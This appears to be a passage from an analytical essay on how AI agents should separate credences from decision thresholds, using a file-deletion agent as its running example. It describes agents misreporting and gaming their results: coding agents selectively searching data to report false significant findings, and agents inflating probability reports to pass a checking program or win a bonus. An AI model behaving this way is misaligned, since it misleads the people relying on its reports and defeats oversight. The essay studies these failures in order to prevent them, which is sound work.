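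A penalty for deleting has the opposite effect. If the law requires the company to keep the folder and the fine for deleting it is 5, *G* becomes 1 − 5 = −4 and *L* becomes 99 + 5 = 104. The formula gives a threshold of 104 / 100 = 1.04. No credence can exceed 1, so the agent should never delete the folder. This is the right answer because deleting the folder would be illegal even if the agent were certain that nobody uses it.

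*G* appears only once in the formula, but it is both the benefit of correctly deleting an abandoned folder (a direct role) and the loss from wrongly keeping one (an indirect role). A manager who doubles *G* because she wants the space will set the same threshold as one who doubles it because she hates to see space wasted, so nobody could tell from the threshold which reason was behind it.

This does no harm, because values may play either role in choosing an action. The rule forbids a change in *c*, which the agent should be able to work out without knowing *G* or *L*.

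### An agent that is 97 per cent sure

Suppose the agent is 97 per cent sure that some files are unused, again with *G* = 1 and *L* = 99. It can also run a conclusive check, which reduces the payoff by 0.5.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 99 | −2 |
| Leave the files | Baseline | 0 |
| Check, then delete only if unused | 0.97 × 1 − 0.5 | 0.47 |

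The agent should check. Its credence is below 0.99, so it shouldn't delete the files on its current evidence, but if it leaves them, it will very likely miss a gain.

The formula compares only acting with refraining, so an agent with a third option has to value that option separately. Here the option of checking first raises the credence needed for deleting without a check. At a credence of 0.99, deleting and leaving are both worth 0, while checking is worth 0.49. Deleting without a check is best only when the expected loss from a wrong deletion, (1 − *c*) × 99, is less than 0.5, the loss from checking, which requires a credence of about 0.995.

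### Why caution belongs in the threshold

A designer worried about lost files might instead try to make the agent careful by lowering its credence, say from 0.97 to 0.80. The agent would then refuse to delete the files, as she wanted, but it would also use the lowered credence for other decisions.

Suppose the company later sets up an archive from which staff can restore files. Archiving unused files gains 1, and archiving files in use loses 5, because someone only has to wait while they are restored. The threshold is 5 / 6, or about 0.83. With its original credence of 0.97, the agent would value archiving at 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82, which is better than any option it had before. With the lowered credence of 0.80, it would value archiving at 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20 and refuse.

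The lowered credence isn't even cautious in every decision. Suppose the disk is failing and the agent can pay 10 to protect the files, which saves 99 if anybody uses them. At a 3 per cent chance of use, the expected saving is 2.97, so the fee isn't worth paying. At 20 per cent it is 19.80, so an adjustment meant to prevent one expensive mistake leads the agent to pay a fee it should have declined.

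Building caution into the agent's estimate also misinforms people who ask for that estimate. If an administrator asks how many of 1,000 similar files are still in use, the agent will answer 200, though the evidence supports about 30. She may then set a strict threshold of her own, unaware that the designer has already made the figure cautious, and the company will apply the same caution twice.

None of this happens if the designer raises *L* for deletion. Increasing it from 99 to 999 raises the threshold for deleting to 0.999 without changing how the agent handles the archive, the failing disk or the administrator's question. Similarly, Jeffrey's doctor and vet could share one probability about the polio vaccine because each could set a different threshold for acting on it.

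### Error costs inside a classifier

The same choice arose earlier for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, considers a bank that uses one to accept or reject applications for credit. The classifier can reject an applicant who would have repaid or accept one who won't. A bank that cares more about security than growth will assign a higher cost to the second mistake. The programmers build these costs into the training, so two banks with the same data but different priorities will get different classifiers.

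Karaca concludes that value judgments play a role in constructing such classifiers, but that measuring how well one fits its test data is purely epistemic, because this only involves comparing its predictions with the true labels. Karaca also counts the reasons for preferring one measure of fit to another as epistemic. If cancer is rare, for example, a classifier that labels every patient healthy will be right about nearly every patient but miss every case of cancer, so the share of correct labels is a misleading measure. Values matter again in choosing test data that represent people fairly and in deciding whether the fit is good enough for the intended use.

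This is a good account of the bank's classifier, which outputs only "accept" or "reject". A verdict has to reflect how bad each kind of error would be, but a probability needn't, and building this into one has the same drawbacks as lowering a credence. Suppose a program learns to estimate the probability that a file is unused from records that count each file in use 99 times. When the evidence supports a probability of 0.97, or odds of about 32 to 1, the program will learn odds of about 1 to 3 and output a "probability" of 0.25. This is below a cut-off of 0.5, just as 0.97 is below 0.99, so the verdict on deletion is the same. For any other purpose the 0.25 is badly wrong, unless the user knows about the factor of 99 and can reverse it.

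### The case for pessimistic estimates

Some researchers nevertheless build caution into their programs' estimates. Their argument for doing so is a serious one from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program has to learn from a fixed record of past actions and can't try anything new.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the argument with a choice between options whose average rewards are uncertain. A program that picks the option with the highest estimated average may pick one that has hardly been tried and looked good by luck. Suppose one clean-up method worked 240 times out of 400 and another worked 3 times out of 4. The second has the higher success rate, 0.75 against 0.60. But Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed average is likely to differ from the true average, gives a 95 per cent lower bound of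 about 0.54 for the first and 0.14 for the second. A pessimistic program chooses the option with the highest lower bound, so it uses the first method.

The program gets a useful guarantee in return. Write *R*(*a*) for the true average reward of option *a*, and *R*⁻(*a*) for its lower bound. Let *a*\* be the best option and *â* the one the program chooses. If the bounds hold, *R*(*â*) is at least *R*⁻(*â*), which is at least *R*⁻(*a*\*) because the program chose the highest bound. It follows that

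*R*(*a*\*) − *R*(*â*) ≤ *R*(*a*\*) − *R*⁻(*a*\*)

The program's loss from choosing the wrong option is therefore no greater than the amount by which it underestimated the best one, no matter how little information it has about the others.

Part of this argument is about accuracy rather than caution. The highest of several noisy estimates is likely to have been inflated by luck, so the raw average usually overstates the success rate of the top-ranked option. If most clean-up methods work about half the time, three successes in four tries support an estimate much closer to 0.5 than to 0.75. An agent that makes this correction is following its evidence, which prize independence allows.

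The rest of the penalty is caution, though researchers sometimes describe it as a change of belief. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, say that for options with few trials "one should tune down the belief on its empirical mean". But the rule they give is to choose the option with the highest value of

estimated reward − penalty

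where the penalty shrinks as the number of trials grows. The estimate and the penalty are separate terms. A program can store both, choose by the difference, and still give the plain estimate to anyone who asks for it.

There is good reason to think of the penalty as part of the choice rather than the belief. When a program can collect more data, the standard strategy is instead to raise its estimates for options it has rarely tried, so that it will try them, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If a method has succeeded in three of four tries, a program that can experiment would then rate it above 0.75, and one that can't would rate it below. The same evidence can't support both ratings as estimates of how well the method works. The programs differ in what they can do next, which gives them a reason to choose differently but not to hold different beliefs about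 the method.

Pessimism is not always the better policy either. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that, for simple choices of this kind, relying on a plain, optimistic or pessimistic estimate is equally good in worst-case performance. Each can beat the others in particular cases. Pessimism does well when the record contains many trials of good options, and optimism may do better when it contains few.

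Keeping the estimate and the penalty apart is harder in a long task. One common method works backwards from the end of the task, subtracts a penalty at each step to get a lower bound on the value, and uses that bound to calculate the step before, so the penalties accumulate. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the difficulty of making all these lower bounds hold at once. A program can divide the permitted chance of error among them, but with many steps the result is far too conservative. With 100 steps and a 5 per cent chance of error overall, each bound may fail only 0.05 per cent of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each bound then has to sit about 3.3 standard errors below its estimate, compared with 1.6 for a single bound. The final value may be safe to act on, but it is a poor estimate of what will happen.

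### Worst-case risk measures

Another way to build in caution is to use a risk measure, which replaces the expected value with a number that gives more weight to bad outcomes. A common one is conditional value at risk. At a level of 10 per cent, it is the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, as defined in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

For the agent that is 97 per cent sure the files are unused, the worst 10 per cent of outcomes from deleting them consists of the 3 per cent chance of losing 99 and a 7 per cent chance of gaining 1. The average of these outcomes is 0.3 × (−99) + 0.7 × 1 = −29. An agent that maximised expected value would calculate the same value for deleting if it were only 70 per cent sure the files were unused.

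*A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (2015) sets out a theorem that every risk measure meeting four consistency conditions equals an expected value under the worst probabilities in some fixed set. Mathematically, then, a cautious agent acts as if it had more pessimistic beliefs.

Those gloomier probabilities should not be treated as the agent's credences, because they change with the decision. In the failing disk example, paying the fee gains 89 if somebody uses the files and loses 10 if nobody does. The worst 10 per cent of outcomes are now all cases in which nobody uses the files, so the agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will. With the same evidence, it earlier acted as if it were only 70 per cent sure. If these were credences, the agent would have two credences in the same claim that differed only because of the payoffs, which would break prize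 independence. The probabilities implied by Wald's minimax rule also change with the decision, but both rules are acceptable as rules for choosing.

### Optimism about the world in control as inference

*Control as inference*, a way of planning, makes the opposite mistake through apparently sound reasoning. It treats deciding what to do as an inference problem. The program assumes that it will succeed, then works out which actions it probably took.

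Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each step of the task an extra variable that records whether the step was "optimal". The probability that it was is e^*r*, where *r* is the reward for that step, adjusted so that it is never above zero. The program then calculates the probability of each action, given that every step was optimal.

This works well if every action has a certain result. If results are uncertain, the supposition of success affects what the program infers about the world as well as what it infers about its actions. The value of an action should be *r* + E[*V*], where *V* is the value of the situation that follows and E is the average over what might happen. The program instead calculates

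*r* + log E[e^*V*]

A single very good outcome can dominate this expression, even when a disaster is also possible.

The example of the 97 per cent credence shows how bad this can be. (We can skip the adjustment that keeps rewards below zero, since it would lower every option by the same amount.) Deleting the files had an expected value of −2. On the new calculation it is worth

log(0.97 × e^1 + 0.03 × e^−99) ≈ 0.97

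Leaving the files is still worth 0 and checking first is worth about 0.48, so the program deletes them. If we suppose that deleting them was a success, the probability that they were unused rises from 0.97 to almost exactly 1.

If we make both payoffs 100 times smaller, so that deletion gains 0.01 or loses 0.99, that probability rises only to about 0.989. Deletion is then worth about −0.009, and the program leaves the files alone. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the program deletes the files only when the stakes are high. It treats its own success as evidence about the files, which is what Douglas forbids.

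According to Levine, the problem arises because the method lets the agent assume some control over how the world responds, when it controls only its actions. The remedy is to hold the world's probabilities at their true values and let the inference adjust only the choice of action. This restores *r* + E[*V*], so deleting the files is worth −2 again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) and *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describe the same tilt towards favourable outcomes and the same restriction that removes it. The restriction amounts to imposing prize independence on the program's model of the world. A designer who plans with this method should make sure the restriction is in place.

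### When a shaded estimate does no harm

The maximum load on a lift's sign may be well below what would break the cable. This is harmless because the sign is there to stop people overloading the lift, and everyone understands it as a limit. An estimate that an agent has deliberately lowered is also harmless if it serves one decision and is clearly labelled as a bound.

Neither condition is enough on its own. If the agent stores 0.80 without a label, another program or a later run of the same agent may mistake it for a credence. The labeled bound "at least 0.80" is true when the evidence supports 0.97, but it can't justify archiving the files at a threshold of 0.83. An agent with several decisions to make should therefore store the 0.97 and calculate a bound from it when a decision requires one.

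### Telling a bad threshold from a bad belief

When an agent takes a risk it shouldn't have taken, either its threshold was too low or its credence was too high. The two faults need different fixes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports an experiment that helps to tell them apart.

Barkan and colleagues offered language models nine contracts in a row, each for a short Python program. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code passed all the tests and lost $1 if it didn't. Declining cost nothing. Before each decision, the model stated how likely it was to succeed, with access to the results of its earlier contracts. The tasks were chosen so that each model could solve half of them, and the experiment ran 512 series, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract would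 break even on average, while one that predicted its own successes perfectly would accept half the contracts and earn 50 cents per contract offered.

With $1 at stake either way, the threshold for maximising expected profit is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Barkan and colleagues estimated the models' thresholds from their choices instead of assuming this figure. They grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had made so far, and for each group they found the cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Nearly all of each model's decisions fell on the expected side of these cut-offs. The choices were also consistent with maximising some utility that rises with profit. All the models were averse to risk, meaning that their thresholds for accepting were above 0.5.

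We can infer a model's attitude to losses from its cut-off *c*, since *L* / *G* = *c* / (1 − *c*) at the threshold. For example, a model that accepts contracts only when its stated chance is above 0.7 treats losing a dollar as about 2.3 times as important as gaining one. This calculation assumes that the model's stated chance is its credence. Without that assumption, we couldn't separate the effects of its credence and its values on the cut-off.

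Every model remained overconfident in its stated chances of success through all nine contracts, even after seeing itself fail about half the time. In a separate test on 1,140 tasks, all the models overestimated how many they would solve, though most predicted which ones better than chance. When models fixed faults in real software, using up to 70 tool calls per task, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

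So the models mostly acted sensibly on wrong beliefs, though the evidence that they acted sensibly is weaker than it looks. Barkan and colleagues fitted the cut-offs after seeing the choices, and a very low cut-off will almost perfectly fit a model that accepts almost everything. Each model also gave its estimated chance of success and its decision in the same reply, so it may have made one match the other. The models also answered without hidden reasoning, and the newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer recent.

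Good results can also hide both overconfidence and loss aversion. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of what it was offered, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. Its stated chances of success were still too high, but they had fallen slightly, and this was enough to put many contracts below its high threshold for accepting them. This was the main reason it became more selective. Its overconfidence and loss aversion had partly cancelled out. An employer who looked only at its profits would think it was well calibrated, and would have to ask how likely it was to finish a job to discover that it wasn't.

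The experiment can't show that the models' goals caused their overconfidence. The prize was $1 throughout, so we don't know whether a larger one would have raised the chances the models stated. A model could be overconfident because it has learned little about its own limits. Its belief would be bad whether or not it broke Douglas's rule, and raising the threshold for action wouldn't correct it.

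Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a clear case of bad thresholds. They let models answer or skip exam questions, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for skipping and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its credence is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and at 100 it needs about 0.99. The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is what prize independence requires. But they also kept answering almost every question, and telling them to use their confidence in deciding made a negligible difference.

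Wang and colleagues then made the decision for the models by applying the right threshold to each model's stated confidence. These are some of the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Score when the model decided | Score with the right threshold applied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
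| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The table helps separate losses caused by a bad threshold from losses caused by bad beliefs. A model can always score 0 by skipping every question, so if its stated confidence were accurate, the right threshold would not give it a negative score over many questions. Any loss left in the last column must come mainly from bad beliefs. GPT-5 nano has almost no loss left, so its losses came from its threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash still has more than half of its loss, because it was often very confident and wrong.

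The two studies' seemingly conflicting findings on whether models act on their stated confidence are compatible, because Barkan and colleagues never varied the payoffs. A model that always used the same cut-off could look rational when the stakes were fixed at $1, but it would keep that cut-off when a mistake became 100 times as expensive. The choice of models also matters, since Wang and colleagues tested mostly small or fast ones, while the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested came close to the thresholds in their instructions.

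The easiest way to protect the server agent against a bad threshold is the one Wang and colleagues used. A separate program can request the agent's credence, compare it with *L* / (*L* + *G*), and block the deletion if the credence is too low. This will stop an agent that deletes files at 0.97 when it needs 0.99, but not one that reports 0.995 when the logs support only 0.7.

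## Choosing what to investigate and when to stop

An agent's credence depends on the evidence it has read, and the agent usually chooses what to read. A server agent whose goal is to clear space could open only the logs least likely to show anyone using the folder. Its reasoning from those logs might be faultless, and it might even satisfy prize independence, because the payoffs would have affected which logs it read but not what it concluded from them.

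### Douglas's limit on methods

Opening a log is an action, so values may guide it directly. The agent may start with the largest folder because clearing it would free the most space. Similarly, in an example Douglas gives in *Values in Social Science*, a scientist may study butterflies because she finds them beautiful. Values may also rule out a method. If the quickest way to learn whether an employee uses the folder is to read her private messages, the company may forbid it, and the agent must then rely on a less certain estimate.

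In Douglas's terms, privacy then outweighs the value of the knowledge. She objects when a value *undermines* knowledge instead. She imagines a social scientist who is convinced that caring for a dog is good training for parenthood and wants evidence that will persuade the public. He compares rates of child abuse among parents who did and didn't raise dogs first, but he excludes apparent sociopaths as "outliers" and presumes that any dog owner who abused a child was one. He may be right about dogs, but his study could hardly have shown that he was wrong, and Douglas requires methods that can produce "empirical surprises".

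Douglas (2016) condemns studies whose results are "practically guaranteed by the methods chosen so no genuine test is possible". In one case, researchers tested whether synthetic substances act like oestrogen, but used a strain of mouse known for not responding to oestrogen. She thinks the distinction between direct and indirect roles doesn't help with such cases, since values may play either role in choosing a method. The researchers' fault is that they cared too little about finding out the answer. In *The importance of values for science*, Douglas (2023) also criticises demanding ever stronger evidence to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, and observes that people who abuse values in these ways hide what they are doing.

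Researchers who rig a test have to hide the rigging, because the result is no evidence to anyone who knows about it. If the mice they chose would show no reaction whether or not a substance acts like oestrogen, a reader who knows this won't change her credence. The study can mislead only people who don't know how the mice were chosen, or who have forgotten.

### What selective search can do to a careful reasoner

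The same point holds more generally. Let *p*(*H*) be a reasoner's credence in a claim, and *p*(*H* | *e*) the credence she will have after seeing a result *e*. If she updates correctly, then

Σ *p*(*e*) × *p*(*H* | *e*) = *p*(*H*)

The sum runs over all the results she might see. Her average later credence equals her starting one, so she can't expect any search to make her more confident. If some results would raise her credence, others must lower it.

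Derek Parfit suggested that someone who wants to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that such a reader already expects a one-sided case, so a book should persuade her only if its case is stronger than she expected. Asking a friend to tell you if you are popular and otherwise say nothing would be equally pointless, because silence would be evidence that you are unpopular. Similarly, if the server agent asks a search tool only for signs that the folder is abandoned, an empty reply is evidence that somebody uses it.

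But an investigator can influence how often a credence reaches a threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who will convict if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. Both start with a credence of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses the tests but must by law report every result. If the tests always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of the time.

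The prosecutor does better with tests that point to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. These tests point to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. If they do, the judge's credence in guilt is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. Otherwise it is 0. Her average credence is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, but she convicts 60 per cent of the time, even though she knows how the prosecutor chose the tests.

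No other tests could do better. If a credence reaches a threshold *t* with probability *q*, those cases alone contribute at least *q* × *t* to the average. So *q* can't be more than the starting credence divided by *t*, which here is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

An agent could do the same with its own threshold. Suppose its credence that a folder is abandoned is 0.7, and it needs 5/6 to archive the folder, because archiving again gains 1 if the folder is abandoned and loses 5 if it isn't. If the agent read the log for the past year, it would learn which is true, and it would archive the folder 70 per cent of the time. But suppose that in any given month people don't open 7 in 15 of the folders they still use. If the agent reads only last month's log, it will find no visits with a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 7/15 = 0.84. Its credence will then rise to 0.7 / 0.84 = 5/6, which is just enough to archive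 the folder, so it can do so 84 per cent of the time.

Every credence in this example is correct, but the company does worse when the agent uses the short log. With the full log, the agent archives only abandoned folders, which is worth 0.7 on average. With the short log, the gains and losses cancel, so the company does no better than if the agent left every folder alone. Douglas's limit doesn't exclude the short log, because it is a genuine test that finds visits 16 per cent of the time, so designers need a stricter rule than hers.

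A high threshold leaves less room for this. An agent that starts at 0.7 can reach 0.99 at most 71 per cent of the time (0.7 / 0.99), barely more than the 70 per cent it would get with a conclusive check.

The average-credence result applies to what a reasoner expects of her own credence, not someone else's. An agent with a credence of 0.7 can expect a conclusive check to raise, on average, the credence of an administrator who starts at 0.4. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, consider a politician who designs an experiment to make a bureaucrat work harder. In their example, no experiment helps the politician if the two start with the same beliefs, but one can help if their beliefs differ.

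The result can also fail for reasoners who can't tell what their evidence is. Philosophers called externalists think this happens. On their view, seeing a red wall gives you conclusive evidence that it is red, but if you see a white wall under a red light, you can't tell that you lack this evidence. Salow imagines asking a friend to paint a white wall red if he is popular and to shine a red light on it if he isn't. If the externalists were right, looking at the wall could give him evidence that he is popular but never evidence that he isn't, which he considers absurd. *Updating for Externalists* concludes that externalists should adopt a different rule for updating beliefs. An agent avoids the problem if its evidence consists of log entries and it keeps a complete list of those it has read.

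### Stopping at a welcome result

An agent could also keep gathering evidence until its credence passes 0.9. Salow accepts that this stopping rule makes a credence above 0.9 more likely without necessarily biasing the inquiry. If the agent's credence starts at 0.7, it can pass 0.9 at most 0.7 / 0.9 = 78 per cent of the time.

He also discusses someone who tosses a coin until it has landed heads more often than tails. She knows that the coin is either fair or biased towards heads, so she is sure to reach this point eventually. Reaching it does not guarantee that her evidence will favour bias. Suppose a biased coin would land heads 60 per cent of the time. If she stops after one toss, the result favours bias by 1.2 to 1. If she stops after 50 heads and 49 tails, it favours a fair coin by about 6 to 1, because a biased coin would probably have produced far more heads.

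Significance tests don't protect against an experimenter who keeps sampling until the result is significant. Such an experimenter is certain to succeed even if there is no effect, as *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) explains. Statisticians disagree about whether conclusions should depend on the stopping rule. Peter Armitage observed in 1959 that posterior probabilities don't depend on it, and critics of Bayesian methods see this as a defect. Whichever side is right, an agent that reports significance levels has to fix its stopping rule in advance or use a test that allows for repeated looks at the data.

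### How searches distort beliefs in practice

A reasoner who forgets how she selected her evidence can mislead herself. Salow's example is someone who asks a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, knowing she will have forgotten the request. An AI agent can easily end up in this position if it continues a long job from a summary that leaves out its failed searches.

Suppose a coding agent has tried to fix an intermittent fault, and its credence that the fix works is 0.5. The test passes 90 per cent of the time if the fix works and 40 per cent if it doesn't, and the runs are independent. The agent accepts a pass at once but reruns a failed test up to twice, reasoning that the failure may have been a fluke.

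| Results | How often | Credence if every run counts | Credence if only the last run counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 65% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Fail, pass | 16.5% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Fail, fail, pass | 7.65% | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Fail, fail, fail | 10.85% | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The reruns do no harm if the agent counts them all. If it remembers only the last run, its average credence in the fix rises from 0.50 to 0.63 without any improvement in the code. After two failures and a pass, for example, it will be 69 per cent confident that the fix works, although the fix probably doesn't.

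Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how far agents can take this kind of selection. They gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54 per cent (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98 per cent of the time, whereas a valid test would give one 5 per cent of the time. Some tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this didn't solve the problem, because the data had also influenced which analyses they counted.

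The request encouraged the agents to search for something striking, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work. They also don't measure whether the agents believed their findings, but anyone who relied on the reports would have been badly misled.

Gunsilius and colleagues detect selection by resetting an agent and replaying it on random subsets of the data. They compare how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it does so overall. To correct the reported p-value, they multiply it by the ratio of the first rate to the second, so with a ratio of 2.4, a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07. The method assumes that the agent selects in a stable way and describes its analysis accurately, and it requires many extra runs.

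When GPT-6.1-Sol analysed data from a well-known economics paper by David Card and Alan Krueger, it was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis if the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but still reselected its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. So an agent's claim that it searched fairly is weak evidence that it did.

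The preference for one answer may come from the user. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) warns that a researcher's stated expectation, or an instruction to find supportive evidence, may shape an agent's results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help companies compare two versions of a product, and quotes a request to look for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date" from the data. Analysts' limited time used to discourage such searches, but an agent can make each extra comparison with little extra work. If it tests 20 independent measures that the choice of version doesn't affect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

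### Planning the search

Before opening a log, the agent should estimate what the information would be worth to the company. The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after looking, minus the expected value of the best choice now. The agent should look if this exceeds the cost of looking, as it did for the costed check on the unused files.

This calculation gives the agent no reason to choose the short log. At a credence of 0.7, leaving the folder alone is the best choice and is worth 0. Reading the year's log raises the expected value to 0.7, while reading the month's log leaves it at 0. The agent should therefore read the year's log if doing so costs less than 0.7. The calculation must use the company's payoffs, without a bonus for finishing, because an agent rewarded for each folder it archives would prefer the month's log.

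The agent should also choose its stopping rule before it looks. It could read a set number of logs, or stop when the next one isn't worth the effort. The second rule may end the search sooner when the evidence favors one answer than when it favors the other. For example, one visit by an employee yesterday may be enough to show that the folder is in use, but a day without visits is little evidence that it isn't. This difference is acceptable because the rule depends on what the agent could still learn, not on which answer lets it finish its task.

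The agent should also record every search, including those it abandoned, with its reason for stopping. A later run of the coding agent could then see the two failures before the pass. Clinical trial registries serve a similar purpose by making it harder to publish only the successful trials. Records also make audits possible. The team behind the product experiments now checks completed sessions for searches across many measures or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments that somebody extended after seeing the results.

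Finally, the agent should choose its checks before it sees the results and apply them to both answers. The coding agent could run every test three times. If the server agent checks whether recorded visits came from automatic programs, it should also check whether days without visits are gaps in the log.

Scientists also protect themselves by judging evidence "blind". Marc Hauser, a Harvard researcher who studied primate behaviour, was supposed to classify videotapes without knowing what the animals had seen or heard. His assistants reviewed the tapes, classified them differently, and could not see what he claimed to see. Similarly, a separate copy of the model could classify the log entries without being told which answer would finish the job.

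### When unequal scrutiny is right

Sometimes one answer deserves more checking than another because wrongly accepting it would do more harm. The agent that was 97 per cent sure some files were unused had good reason to give up 0.5 for a conclusive check. If it were 97 per cent sure they were in use, it should leave them alone without checking, because a 3 per cent chance of gaining 1 by deleting them is worth only 0.03. The agent should therefore check "unused" more carefully than "in use", even though "unused" is the answer it needs to finish the job.

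The possible harms can also favour accepting a welcome result early. Douglas considers a treatment that did well in a small trial but has substantial side effects. She would normally want larger studies first, but a deadly disease with no alternative treatment may justify experimental use, because waiting for overwhelming evidence would also harm patients.

To tell whether an agent's unequal scrutiny depends on the harm each error would do or on the agent's goal, a designer can imagine giving it the opposite job. If the company asked it to find folders still in use, a wrong deletion would do just as much harm as before, so the agent should check a conclusion of "abandoned" just as carefully. If it would switch to checking "in use" more carefully, its scrutiny depends on its goal.

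## Training an agent without rewarding convenient beliefs

An agent that checks unwelcome answers more carefully than welcome ones may have learned to do so in training. Engineers train an agent by scoring what it does and adjusting its network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If any part of the score rises with the agent's optimism, training will make the agent more optimistic, even if nobody intended it.

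### How a bonus shifts a reported probability

Suppose engineers want the server agent to report how likely a folder is to be abandoned. They can use a *proper scoring rule*, a way of scoring stated probabilities under which reporting one's true credence has the best expected score. The simplest is based on squared error. Let *q* be the reported probability, and let *x* be 1 if the folder turns out to be abandoned and 0 if it doesn't. The score is −(*q* − *x*)². If the agent's credence is *p*, its expected score is

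−*p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the agent does best by reporting *q* = *p*.

Now suppose the people who rate the agent like to hear that a folder is abandoned, and their ratings add a bonus of *b* × *q*. The expected reward becomes

*bq* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

Its slope is *b* − 2(*q* − *p*), which is zero when

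*q* = *p* + *b*/2

With a bonus of *b* = 0.2, an agent with a credence of 0.6 does best by reporting 0.7.

The bonus raises every report by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1, whatever the logs show. The agent gains only *b*²/4 = 0.01 by exaggerating, but training can reinforce a small advantage that recurs over thousands of examples. The company may lose far more. If it deletes folders when the reported probability is at least 0.99, every folder with a true credence above 0.89 will pass. At a credence of 0.9, with a gain of 1 if deletion is right and a loss of 99 if it is wrong, the expected value of deleting is 0.9 − 9.9 = −9.

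A bonus for finishing can distort reports even more. Suppose a separate program blocks any deletion unless the agent reports at least 0.99, and the agent receives a reward of 0.1 for each deletion. An agent with a credence of 0.7 loses (0.99 − 0.7)² ≈ 0.084 in accuracy by reporting 0.99, which is less than the 0.1 it gains. The program protects the company against a bad threshold, but combined with the bonus it gives the agent a reason to inflate its report for every folder with a credence between about 0.67 and 0.99.

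Engineers could make accuracy count *k* times as much, which reduces the shift from the first bonus to *b*/(2*k*). With *k* = 10, the agent would add 0.01 instead of 0.1. Removing the cause of the shift is better. A bonus of *b* × *x*, paid when the folder is abandoned, is worth *b* × *p* on average whatever the agent reports, so the best report is still *p*. If the agent has to earn its reward through deletions, the reward should include the full loss of 99 for deleting a folder in use. The agent then gains from a deletion only when its credence is above 0.99, so at a credence of 0.7 it has no reason to get past the program.

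### When an inflated report becomes an inflated belief

The formula *p* + *b*/2 describes what the agent reports. The network might still compute 0.6 and learn to add 0.1 only when somebody asks. This would mislead administrators, but the agent could keep using 0.6 in its own decisions. If training instead changed the 0.6, every decision that relied on it would be worse.

An agent that reasons from its own text can come to believe its own exaggerated reports. Suppose a bonus for reporting high credences has led an agent to add 0.1 to each report. It has a credence of 0.6, writes 0.7 in its notes, and continues the job in a new conversation. The new run trusts the note, so its credence is 0.7, and it writes 0.8 in the next summary. A third run reads 0.8 and writes 0.9, although nobody has looked at any new evidence. A run that knew about the bonus could subtract 0.1 each time, but the notes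 don't mention it. Engineers could cause the same drift by training a new model on an old model's reports as if they were facts.

The change could also happen inside the network. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that RLHF adjusts the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge, rather than adding a separate layer that leaves them unchanged. RLHF could therefore change what the model believes, but only experiments can show how often it does.

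### Justifications that follow the reward

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) showed how a reward can affect a model's written reasoning. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five separate settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In each of the other four, they rewarded it for recommending one kind of choice, which was either the safer of two options, the riskier one, an immediate payoff, or a larger payoff later. The model produced 16 answers to each training question, and Howe and Carroll used the best and worst as examples of what to prefer and avoid. They repeated this process ten times.

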